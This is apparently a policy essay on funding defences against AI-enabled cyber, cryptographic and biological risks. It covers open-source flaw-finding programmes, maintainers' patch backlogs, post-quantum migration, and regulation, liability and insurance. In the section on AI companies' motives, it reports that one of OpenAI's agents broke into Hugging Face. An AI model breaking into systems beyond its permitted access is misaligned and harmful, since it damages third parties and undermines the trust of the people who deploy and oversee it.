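The next major flaw came to light in December 2021 in Log4j, a free tool that records what a Java program is doing. If the program recorded text containing a certain kind of web address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it, so an attacker could take over some servers by typing such an address into a chat window. A few volunteers maintained Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation. One of them, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, but the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years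 of one person's work.

This time the industry's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) proposed spending about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged $30 million. Germany set up a public fund for open-source software, which later paid for work on Log4j. OpenSSF and the German fund lasted, but their money reached only some of the code that needed it. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, after spending more than two years winning the trust of its one overworked volunteer maintainer. In November 2026, after flaws in the web programming language PHP, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) again asked policymakers for sustained investment.

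### What Glasswing gave

Anthropic offered much more in computing credits than in cash when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits were mainly for the roughly 50 organisations with early access to the model. The donations equal about three hours of Anthropic's operating expenses. Preset, a software company, reports that $1.5 million of the donations went to the Apache Software Foundation and $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation.

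The model was very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update from May reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be both real and serious.

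Few of these flaws had fixes at first. Coopersmith (2026) copied the counts for 22 May to a mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
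| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released about 23 fixes. Even if no new reports arrived, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog at that pace, or about two if half the reports needed no fix.

The security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, VulnCheck used the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have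 released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of how many flaws are gone from the official code, though many users may not have installed the corrected versions. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Daybreak pays for checking as well

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives maintainers more human help. Its open-source branch, described in *Patch the Planet* (2026), pairs the company's models with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits. The engineers ask each project what it needs, reproduce every suspected flaw, remove duplicates, and write and test a fix before the maintainer decides whether to accept it. The first participants included Python, the Go programming language and curl, a tool that moves data between computers.

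OpenAI says its support for open-source security totals $17 million in credits and direct help. The work so far covers 41 projects and has produced 858 findings and 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. Nearly half of the patches have yet to be accepted, even though someone else wrote and tested them. Some may be waiting for review, and others may have been unsuitable.

Maintainers can also apply for a share of the $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI has pledged to frontline defenders. OpenAI now says it will provide this access over six months, rather than the three years assumed in the earlier estimate of yearly spending. If the access costs OpenAI half its announced value, the pledge is worth $500 million in its first year instead of $167 million, which would raise the cautious total for identifiable spending on AI-driven risks from about $3.4 billion to $3.7 billion.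 But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor funding, so the amount open-source projects will receive is not yet known.

### The shortage has moved to fixing

For most of the history of open source, the hard part of securing software was finding the flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test to more than 85% in less than two years. By October, Anthropic had found 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports directly to projects that sign up, without a human checking them first. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) points out that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

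Curl's experience gives an idea of how much work that is. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes an automated email that reported 23 ordinary bugs and 45 security flaws, 44 of which Anthropic itself rated as low severity. Of 34 published reports that VulnCheck counted, curl's team had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many arrive from all sources.

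Suppose a volunteer maintainer has ten hours a week to handle reports of security flaws. Checking a report takes two hours, fixing a real flaw takes another six, and half of the reports are wrong. Each report takes five hours on average, so the volunteer handles two a week and fixes one flaw. If somebody else checked the reports and supplied tested patches that each took two hours to review, the same volunteer could fix five flaws a week. Paying for checking and patching could therefore do more good than paying for a better scanner, even if no project gains a new maintainer.

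Some evidence fits this. KIberblick runs a much smaller search of its own and verifies every flaw before reporting it. It says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though it chose the 15 projects, which may have raised the rate. Companies with paid staff also move faster. Business customers using an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Anthropic contrasts this with open-source fixes, which usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

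Funders have started to respond to the backlog of unfixed flaws. The security vendor Contrast Security reports that in March 2026 HackerOne paused a programme that paid rewards for finding flaws in widely used internet software, because maintainers couldn't keep up with the discoveries. In June, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

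The shortage may not last, since AI models can also write patches and are improving quickly. But a maintainer still has to trust a patch before millions of computers run it, and the XZ attack succeeded by abusing that trust. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring about published flaws, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands still in the queue, which other people with capable models can find independently. Anthropic's ledger already contains more than 1,600 duplicates.

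### Why AI companies pay, and whom they miss

AI companies have several selfish reasons to help. Anthropic says the projects it scanned underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. Helping can also protect a company's reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its pledge less than two months after one of its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company whose model helped criminals exploit a known flaw could also face lawsuits and new regulation.

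These motives produce real fixes, but the fixes tend to go to famous projects. Curl, for example, takes part in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws, and that new projects typically do not qualify. This restriction is sensible, because flooding an exhausted volunteer with unchecked reports would do harm, but it means the projects with the least capacity benefit least from the free scans. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, far more than the 200 or so in Glasswing.

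Companies can fill part of the gap. Red Hat, an IBM company that sells support for open-source software, has fixed 400 flaws through its Lightwell project, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). It offers the project's clearinghouse to its customers, so it has something to charge for even though the code is free. Red Hat has the most reason to fix software its customers run, so a small software library used mainly by schools and charities would still need other funding.

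### Replacing the internet's encryption

Encryption relies on the same shared code, but each user also has to pay to change its own systems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says there is no immediate threat to the public and does not name the affected methods. It backs the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Current US post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the new weaknesses.

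Government timetables for replacing older encryption are slower than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, proposed discouraging the most common older methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. British guidance from 2025 asks large organisations to identify what they need to change by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously expected. If rival developers are less than a year behind, they could find the same weaknesses long before 2035. However, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the companies' statement as strong evidence that no collapse is imminent.

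The best-known estimate of the cost of replacing old encryption covers only American federal agencies. In 2024 the White House put that cost at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. Moving faster would probably cost more, because agencies would have to replace equipment before it wore out. There is no comparable total for private companies, many of which don't know where all their old encryption is.

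A company that switches early may get little for its money, because both ends of a connection need to support the new method. Suppose a firm exchanges data with 100 partners, switching costs $300,000, and each protected connection is worth $5,000 to the firm and $5,000 to the partner. If 40 partners have already switched, the firm would gain only $200,000 by switching, so it will wait, even though its partners would gain another $200,000 and the total benefit would exceed the cost. If all 101 organisations were connected to one another and switched together, each would gain $500,000 before costs. They may still all wait, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security.

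Large suppliers can break the deadlock by switching to post-quantum encryption on their customers' behalf. OpenSSL added the new standards in 2025, and later that year the internet company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the web traffic it received from people already used post-quantum protection against eavesdropping. Most of those people had only updated a browser. The remaining work is expensive and includes upgrading digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, and dealing with old equipment that nobody can update remotely.

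Some caution about switching is reasonable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. A company that had rushed to adopt HAWK would have had to pay for a second switch. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI codebreaking has arrived at an ideal time, because researchers can test the replacements while the world is still choosing among them. New methods also need new code, which can have flaws of its own. Anthropic lists a memory flaw in the way Libgcrypt, a free encryption library, implements one of the new American standards.

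Waiting to replace old encryption is riskier for data that must stay secret for decades, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the old method fails. A hospital that sends patients' records to a small clinic cannot remove that risk alone. If the clinic can't afford to replace its equipment, the hospital could gain by paying part of the bill, but it may wait for the clinic's other partners to pay.

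## Whether regulation, liability and insurance make firms pay

When organisations wait for one another to replace old encryption, a government can require all of them to upgrade. It can also let victims sue firms for harm caused by neglected security, and insurers can then charge firms a yearly premium to cover the possible damages. Private firms would still do the spending, so optimists can treat such laws as part of a working market. But a law helps only if it binds the right firms, makes them buy something useful and covers the harm they do to others.

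| Law | Whom it binds | What it makes them pay for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 critical sectors | Patching, backups, supplier checks and incident reports | Most small organisations |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, security updates and reports of exploited flaws | Customers who don't install updates, and volunteers' free software |
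| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Testing, recovery plans and control of suppliers | Everything outside finance |
| Incident disclosure rules (US) | Listed companies and holders of personal data | Announcing serious incidents and notifying victims | Any general duty to improve security |
| AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | The largest AI developers | Safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Defences for the public |

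### Security rules in Europe

NIS2 sets minimum security standards for organisations such as hospitals, energy networks and public administrations. The most important of them can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fine depends on an organisation's behaviour rather than its losses in an attack, it gives a firm a reason to protect itself even when others would suffer most of the damage.

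EU governments have been slow to write NIS2 into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but only six of the 27 countries had done so by January 2025, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court. Countries in this position rarely pay a fine, because they usually pass the law before the judges rule.

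France's National Assembly approved its bill on 17 November 2026, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026). The bill would bind more than 18,000 organisations (RTL, *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement*, 2026). They would adapt gradually, with the end of 2028 as the target (Musset, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, 2026). Fist and colleagues estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every five months. If that rate continues, they will double five times between the vote and the end of 2028.

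The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the problem of buyers who cannot judge quality, because it binds sellers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn of a flaw that attackers are exploiting have had to report it within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development.

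The Act's remaining duties begin in December 2027 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*). These include providing free security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in somebody else's component will also have to share the fix with the component's maintainer, which could bring paid engineering to small open-source projects that no large company has adopted. The IT Nerd quotes Doc McConnell, a former American official now at a product-security company, who says that many manufacturers lack accurate lists of the software in their products. If so, some of the first spending will go on compiling those lists.

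The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must test their systems, plan for outages and put security terms into contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors can also inspect the most important suppliers directly. This helps with the weakest-link problem, because one badly run supplier can expose many banks at once.

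### Disclosure in the United States

American law relies more on requiring companies to disclose incidents. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost, and every other state later did the same. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of judging it material to investors.

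A 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The agency responsible moved its target for the final rules from October 2025 to May 2026. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expected reporting to begin in 2026 and argued that it could have started 20 years earlier if regulators had not left the job to insurers.

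Disclosing a data breach costs companies money mainly because it leads to lawsuits. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), found that the average breached company spent $170,000 on notifying people and $1.07 million on legal costs.

### Rules for AI developers

California's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according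 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws may make AI models safer, and incident reports could warn defenders. But a developer can comply with all of them without paying for any hospital backups or pathogen sensors. The penalties are also small. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California caps its fines at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the fine may be less than a thousandth of the harm. Victims can still sue under ordinary law. Schwarcz and Wolff still prefer California's approach to a law built on liability, because nobody can measure AI risks well without better data on incidents.

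### Did the rules change anything?

The best evidence comes from the American notification laws, because states passed them in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared reported identity thefts across states between 2002 and 2009, before and after each law began, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This is a modest benefit from an inexpensive rule. The reduction doesn't show that companies became more secure, since people who are warned of a breach can also protect themselves by watching their accounts.

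The European evidence comes only from surveys. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals at organisations in critical sectors, 83% of them large. About 70% named legal compliance as a main reason for their security spending, far more than named any other reason. Yet the median security budget rose only from €1.4 million to €1.5 million, and security's share of the IT budget stayed at about 9%. Organisations may have paid for compliance partly by cutting other security work, or the rules may have prevented a fall in spending. The answers also describe spending in 2024, when most countries had yet to apply NIS2, so this is an early test.

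Respondents most often said their spending had improved compliance (45%), while about 41% said it had helped them identify and reduce risks and 35% said they detected incidents faster. Patching remained slow. About 28% of the organisations, and 51% of small and medium-sized ones, took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems, whereas attackers now start using a newly disclosed flaw within days. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56% of organisations took more than a month to patch, and in the new survey 63% took a month or longer. The samples differ, but there is no sign of improvement.

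Philippou and colleagues found that 81% of banks felt prepared for an attack through a supplier, while no other sector exceeded 62%. They link this to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and to close supervision by the European Central Bank. Banks also have more money than most organisations and lose a lot of it when their systems fail, so regulation doesn't explain all of the difference.

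The sectors that lag on cybersecurity mostly have little money to spend. ENISA's 2026 assessment found security improving overall, with banking, electricity and telecommunications ahead and health, public administration and water behind, according to CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2*. In an earlier survey, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, 34% of small and medium-sized organisations said they would be unable to ask for the extra budget they needed to comply. Only 4% of all respondents were investing in post-quantum encryption, and another 14% planned to.

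### Paying for the paperwork

A rule can raise spending on security and still reduce protection. Suppose a clinic spends $400,000 a year on security, all of it on measures that stop attacks. A new law raises its budget to $500,000, but $300,000 of that now goes to consultants, written policies and certificates that don't stop attacks. The clinic then spends only $200,000 on measures that do, half as much as before.

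Laws can lead firms to spend money in the wrong place, as happened in American hospitals. Many state notification laws exempted encrypted data, which rewarded hospitals for buying encryption software. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses among hospitals that used it, and more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Encryption does little against an employee with a password, and staff may have become less careful. Kwon and Johnson's finding that voluntary investment best predicted good security in American health care also suggests that legal requirements can misdirect spending.

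This is more a reason to improve the rules than to have none. A regulator will get more protection by checking how quickly a hospital installs urgent fixes than by checking whether it has a patching policy. But checking installation speed requires skilled inspectors, and regulators would compete with banks and security vendors to hire them.

### When suing works

If liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, the firm can work out which precautions are worth buying, and a regulator doesn't have to choose them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability addresses the main problem with advanced AI, which is that developers and their customers get the benefits while other people bear much of the risk.

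The payment card industry shows how well this can work. Until October 2015, American banks usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to the bank or shop that had failed to adopt chip technology. By Visa's count, counterfeit fraud at shops that had adopted chips fell by 87% by March 2019, though some criminals moved to online fraud, where chips don't help. Everyone involved could trace each fraudulent payment to a shop and a bank, and both could pay. The networks moved the loss by contract, without a new law, so the example also supports the case for leaving security to markets.

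Harm from AI is often harder to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who did know would face a dispute over how much blame belonged to the AI developer, the maker of the flawed software, the attacker, and the victim for patching slowly.

Contracts and court rules also protect software companies from liability. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. A Georgia judge let most of Delta's claims go ahead in 2025, but many customers would not risk such a lawsuit. American courts also often refuse to compensate people who have no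 contract with the company if its carelessness caused them only financial loss.

The EU's revised product liability rules go further. They cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A failure to supply security updates can make a product defective, so a patient hurt by a hacked insulin pump could claim compensation.

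But the rules compensate only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of private data. They give nothing to a hospital that cancels operations after an attack or a pensioner who loses savings to a phishing email. The rules also exempt free software that volunteers supply outside any business. A separate EU directive on AI liability might have helped more victims, but the Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

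### A $10 billion firm that could do $100 billion of harm

Even if courts worked perfectly, they couldn't collect more money than a company has. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It therefore has reason to take only a tenth of the expected harm into account.

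Suppose a precaution costing $150 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, more than three times its cost, but save the company only $50 million, so a company that thinks only of its shareholders won't buy it. The company would also lose no more if the damage rose to $1 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* tries to correct this weakness of liability.

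Noema proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. Courts would impose them in smaller cases, which the company can still afford, to reflect the disaster that the same carelessness might have caused. This works only if smaller cases are frequent enough. The AI company ignores $90 billion of the damage from an accident expected once a century. If its carelessness also causes one $100 million accident a year, punitive damages of $900 million each time would make up the difference. If smaller accidents happen only once a decade, each would need punitive damages of $9 billion, and the first would nearly bankrupt the company. Those damages would also be 90 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times would be constitutional.

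Liability also has a limit that larger awards would not remove. A supporter who wants it at the centre of AI governance concedes, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, that it is a poor tool for funding public goods such as safety research. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to keep its own model from helping a terrorist, but much less reason to pay for pathogen sensors, which would mostly detect outbreaks unrelated to the company.

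### Why an insurer might pay for everyone's protection

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fire. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing from them for it. An insurer that covers most of the street benefits from every fire that doesn't spread, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would buy. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the research came before that job.)

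The same applies to the software flaw that costs each of 1,000 firms $50,000 a year. An insurer that insures 200 of them and covers 80% of their losses pays out $8 million a year because of the flaw. It could buy the $2 million fix and recover the money in three months, and the other 800 firms would get the fix free. An insurer with only 20 firms would need two and a half years. Cyber policies usually last one year, so by then some clients would have left and the rest would be asking for lower premiums. Insurers are therefore most likely to fund protection when a few of them dominate the market and the benefit comes quickly.

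Trout also gives historical evidence. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery may explain part of the drop.

Cyber insurance has disappointed by comparison. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would identify the best protections and reward clients for using them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this never happened. Most insurers set premiums by a client's revenue and industry, because they cannot tell from a questionnaire whether the client has configured its defences properly, so a client that improves its security may save nothing on its premium. Insurers also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums.

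Some of insurers' services may even make security worse. When a client suffers a breach, the insurer often supplies lawyers, who may keep investigators' findings off paper so they can't be used in court. The client then pays less in damages but learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts that this happens and wants disclosure laws to discourage it.

Trout answers that insurers have begun to learn how to price risk. Some now scan clients' systems continuously, and insurers widely require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. But only about 5% of organisations in the survey by Philippou and colleagues named insurers' requirements as a main reason for their security spending. Insurers seem able to spread a few simple precautions, which is useful but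 much less than the government hoped for in 2012.

Suppose a law requires the AI company worth $10 billion to carry $40 billion of cover. Whether it then buys the $150 million precaution depends on how insurers set the premium. An insurer that can verify the precaution would expect to save $200 million a year in claims and could lower the premium by that much. Added to the $50 million the company already stood to save, this makes the precaution worth buying. If the insurer bases the premium only on revenue, the precaution doesn't lower it and the company still refuses.

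Trout argues that even a crude premium does some good, because it rises as the company does more business. Compulsory cover costing $400 million a year might discourage the company from releasing a risky product at all. But it would discourage careful and careless companies alike, so it would reduce harm less efficiently than a premium based on safety.

### Why cover runs out

Insurance works best when few clients suffer losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in any year. It will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million is enough to pay every claim in almost any year.

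If all the clients rely on one cloud service and would lose their money together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer now needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting their capital at risk, each client's premium rises from about $110,000 to about $1 million, and few would pay that to cover an expected loss of $100,000. Many businesses already depend on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could cause losses at many of them at once.

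Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments blamed on Russia's military, spread around the world in 2017 and cost about $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing their policies' exclusion for acts of war. An American appeal court sided with Merck in 2023. By then, Lloyd's of London had told the insurers in its market to explicitly exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Businesses now have less cover for the attacks that would also do the most harm to others.

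In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Trout reports that leading developers cannot buy enough insurance even for the lawsuits they already face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the damage in the $100 billion example.

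An insurance exclusion may improve safety by making a company more careful, since the company has to bear the loss itself. As with liability, this incentive fails once the loss is more than the company can pay.

Catastrophe bonds can bring in more capital for insurers. Investors buy a bond that pays high interest, and if a specified disaster occurs, they lose their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that a large AI incident could create a market for such bonds. The market for cyber bonds is small. The insurer Beazley issued the first in January 2023, for $45 million, and four larger ones raised $415 million around the end of that year, about 4% of the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack.

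Some bonds pay out when a measurable trigger occurs, such as a cloud service being down for a set number of hours. This avoids arguments over each claim, but the payout may not match the actual loss, as Tomei and colleagues illustrate with the CrowdStrike failure. Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane has little effect on their other assets. A disaster involving a widely used AI model might also lower the value of their shares, so they would demand more interest.

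When losses are too large for private capital, insurers turn to the state. After paying out $32.5 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism or charged so much that lenders delayed building projects. Congress responded with a backstop under which the government pays 80% of insurers' terrorism losses above a deductible once the total passes $200 million, up to a limit of $100 billion a year. Insurers have asked for something similar for cyberattacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear which disasters the government would include or what it would want in return.

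Without an agreed scheme, governments improvise. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which was reportedly uninsured against it. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company. The guarantee probably saved some suppliers, but it also showed large employers that the state may help them if they go without insurance. A backstop agreed in advance could charge members for the protection and require them to patch software quickly and keep working backups.

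### Governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues want to rely more on these private pressures than on detailed regulation. They propose using insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and due diligence by investors. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks already discourages companies from adopting it, so developers can win customers by proving their products safe. A government could help by standardising what developers disclose. Regulation can also be costly for young companies. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turned a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

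Their account of how an investor values an AI project also shows why other people's losses need separate attention. The risk-adjusted value is

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain it is and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. With an expected return of $100 million, an uncertainty of $200 million and λ at 0.2, the project is worth $60 million and the investor goes ahead. If the project is also expected to do $80 million of harm to strangers, its value to everyone is −$20 million. But E(X) counts only the investor's own return, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, so the project still looks profitable unless a law makes somebody pay for the harm.

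By one calculation, directing 1% of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds towards responsible AI would provide about $330 billion. The calculation gives no reason to expect investors to do this. Most of the money would also buy shares in AI companies that investors considered responsible, which might make those companies' models safer but wouldn't pay for, say, a water utility's security staff.

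Critics reply that these markets depend on government from the start. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies take the harm they cause into account unless the law first makes them liable for it. A company that doesn't have to compensate the people it harms has no reason to insure against their claims. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers cannot price the risk without clear liability rules, and that only a government can set minimum standards for every company and license those who check compliance.

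Hadfield and Freedman propose that a government decide which outcomes it wants, for example a limit on how much an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that licensed private organisations compete to test developers against them. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that submitted to such tests had taken reasonable care. The approach is attractive because private testers can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. But developers may choose the most lenient tester, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government withdraw a tester's licence, which helps only if officials can recognise a bad test before it leads to an accident.

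Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. If one member caused a disaster, the others would help pay, so each would have a reason to watch its rivals and share the cost of safety research. Without a mutual, large companies could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, leaving no outsider in a position to object. American nuclear operators already use both a mutual and a shared insurance pool, and serious safety incidents at their plants have fallen by more than 90%. But the government also regulates them strictly, and federal law caps the industry's total liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion, so the public bears the risk of losses above that amount.

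A mutual would suit AI developers because they are few, rich and easy to identify. It would do little for the organisations that AI-enabled attackers are likely to harm. Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, asks the American government for legal protection for companies that follow approved practices, an insurance backstop and an end to duplicated rules. His members would gain from all of these, but he also wants grants and tax relief for small firms and under-resourced infrastructure operators, whose problem he describes as "about capital, not will". Fines, damages and premiums would take money from a small water utility that already has too little to spend on security.

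## Biological defences, which have few private buyers

Serious epidemics are much rarer than cyberattacks and their harm is spread more widely, so few customers buy protection in advance. Governments are the main buyers, and they tend to lose interest once an outbreak ends.

AI could make outbreaks more likely by giving more people expert knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems, but laboratory work is harder than answering questions. In a randomised trial by the research group Active Site in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of basic virology tasks. Those with AI were no more likely to complete them than those with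 only the internet, though models have improved a great deal since then. This kind of evidence also has few private buyers, and AI developers pay for some of it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, is funding a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

### Who would buy each defence

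Governments are the natural buyers of pathogen surveillance, such as testing sewage for new viruses, because an early warning is a public good. Detection can even hurt the country that pays for it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many governments banned travellers from southern Africa within days.

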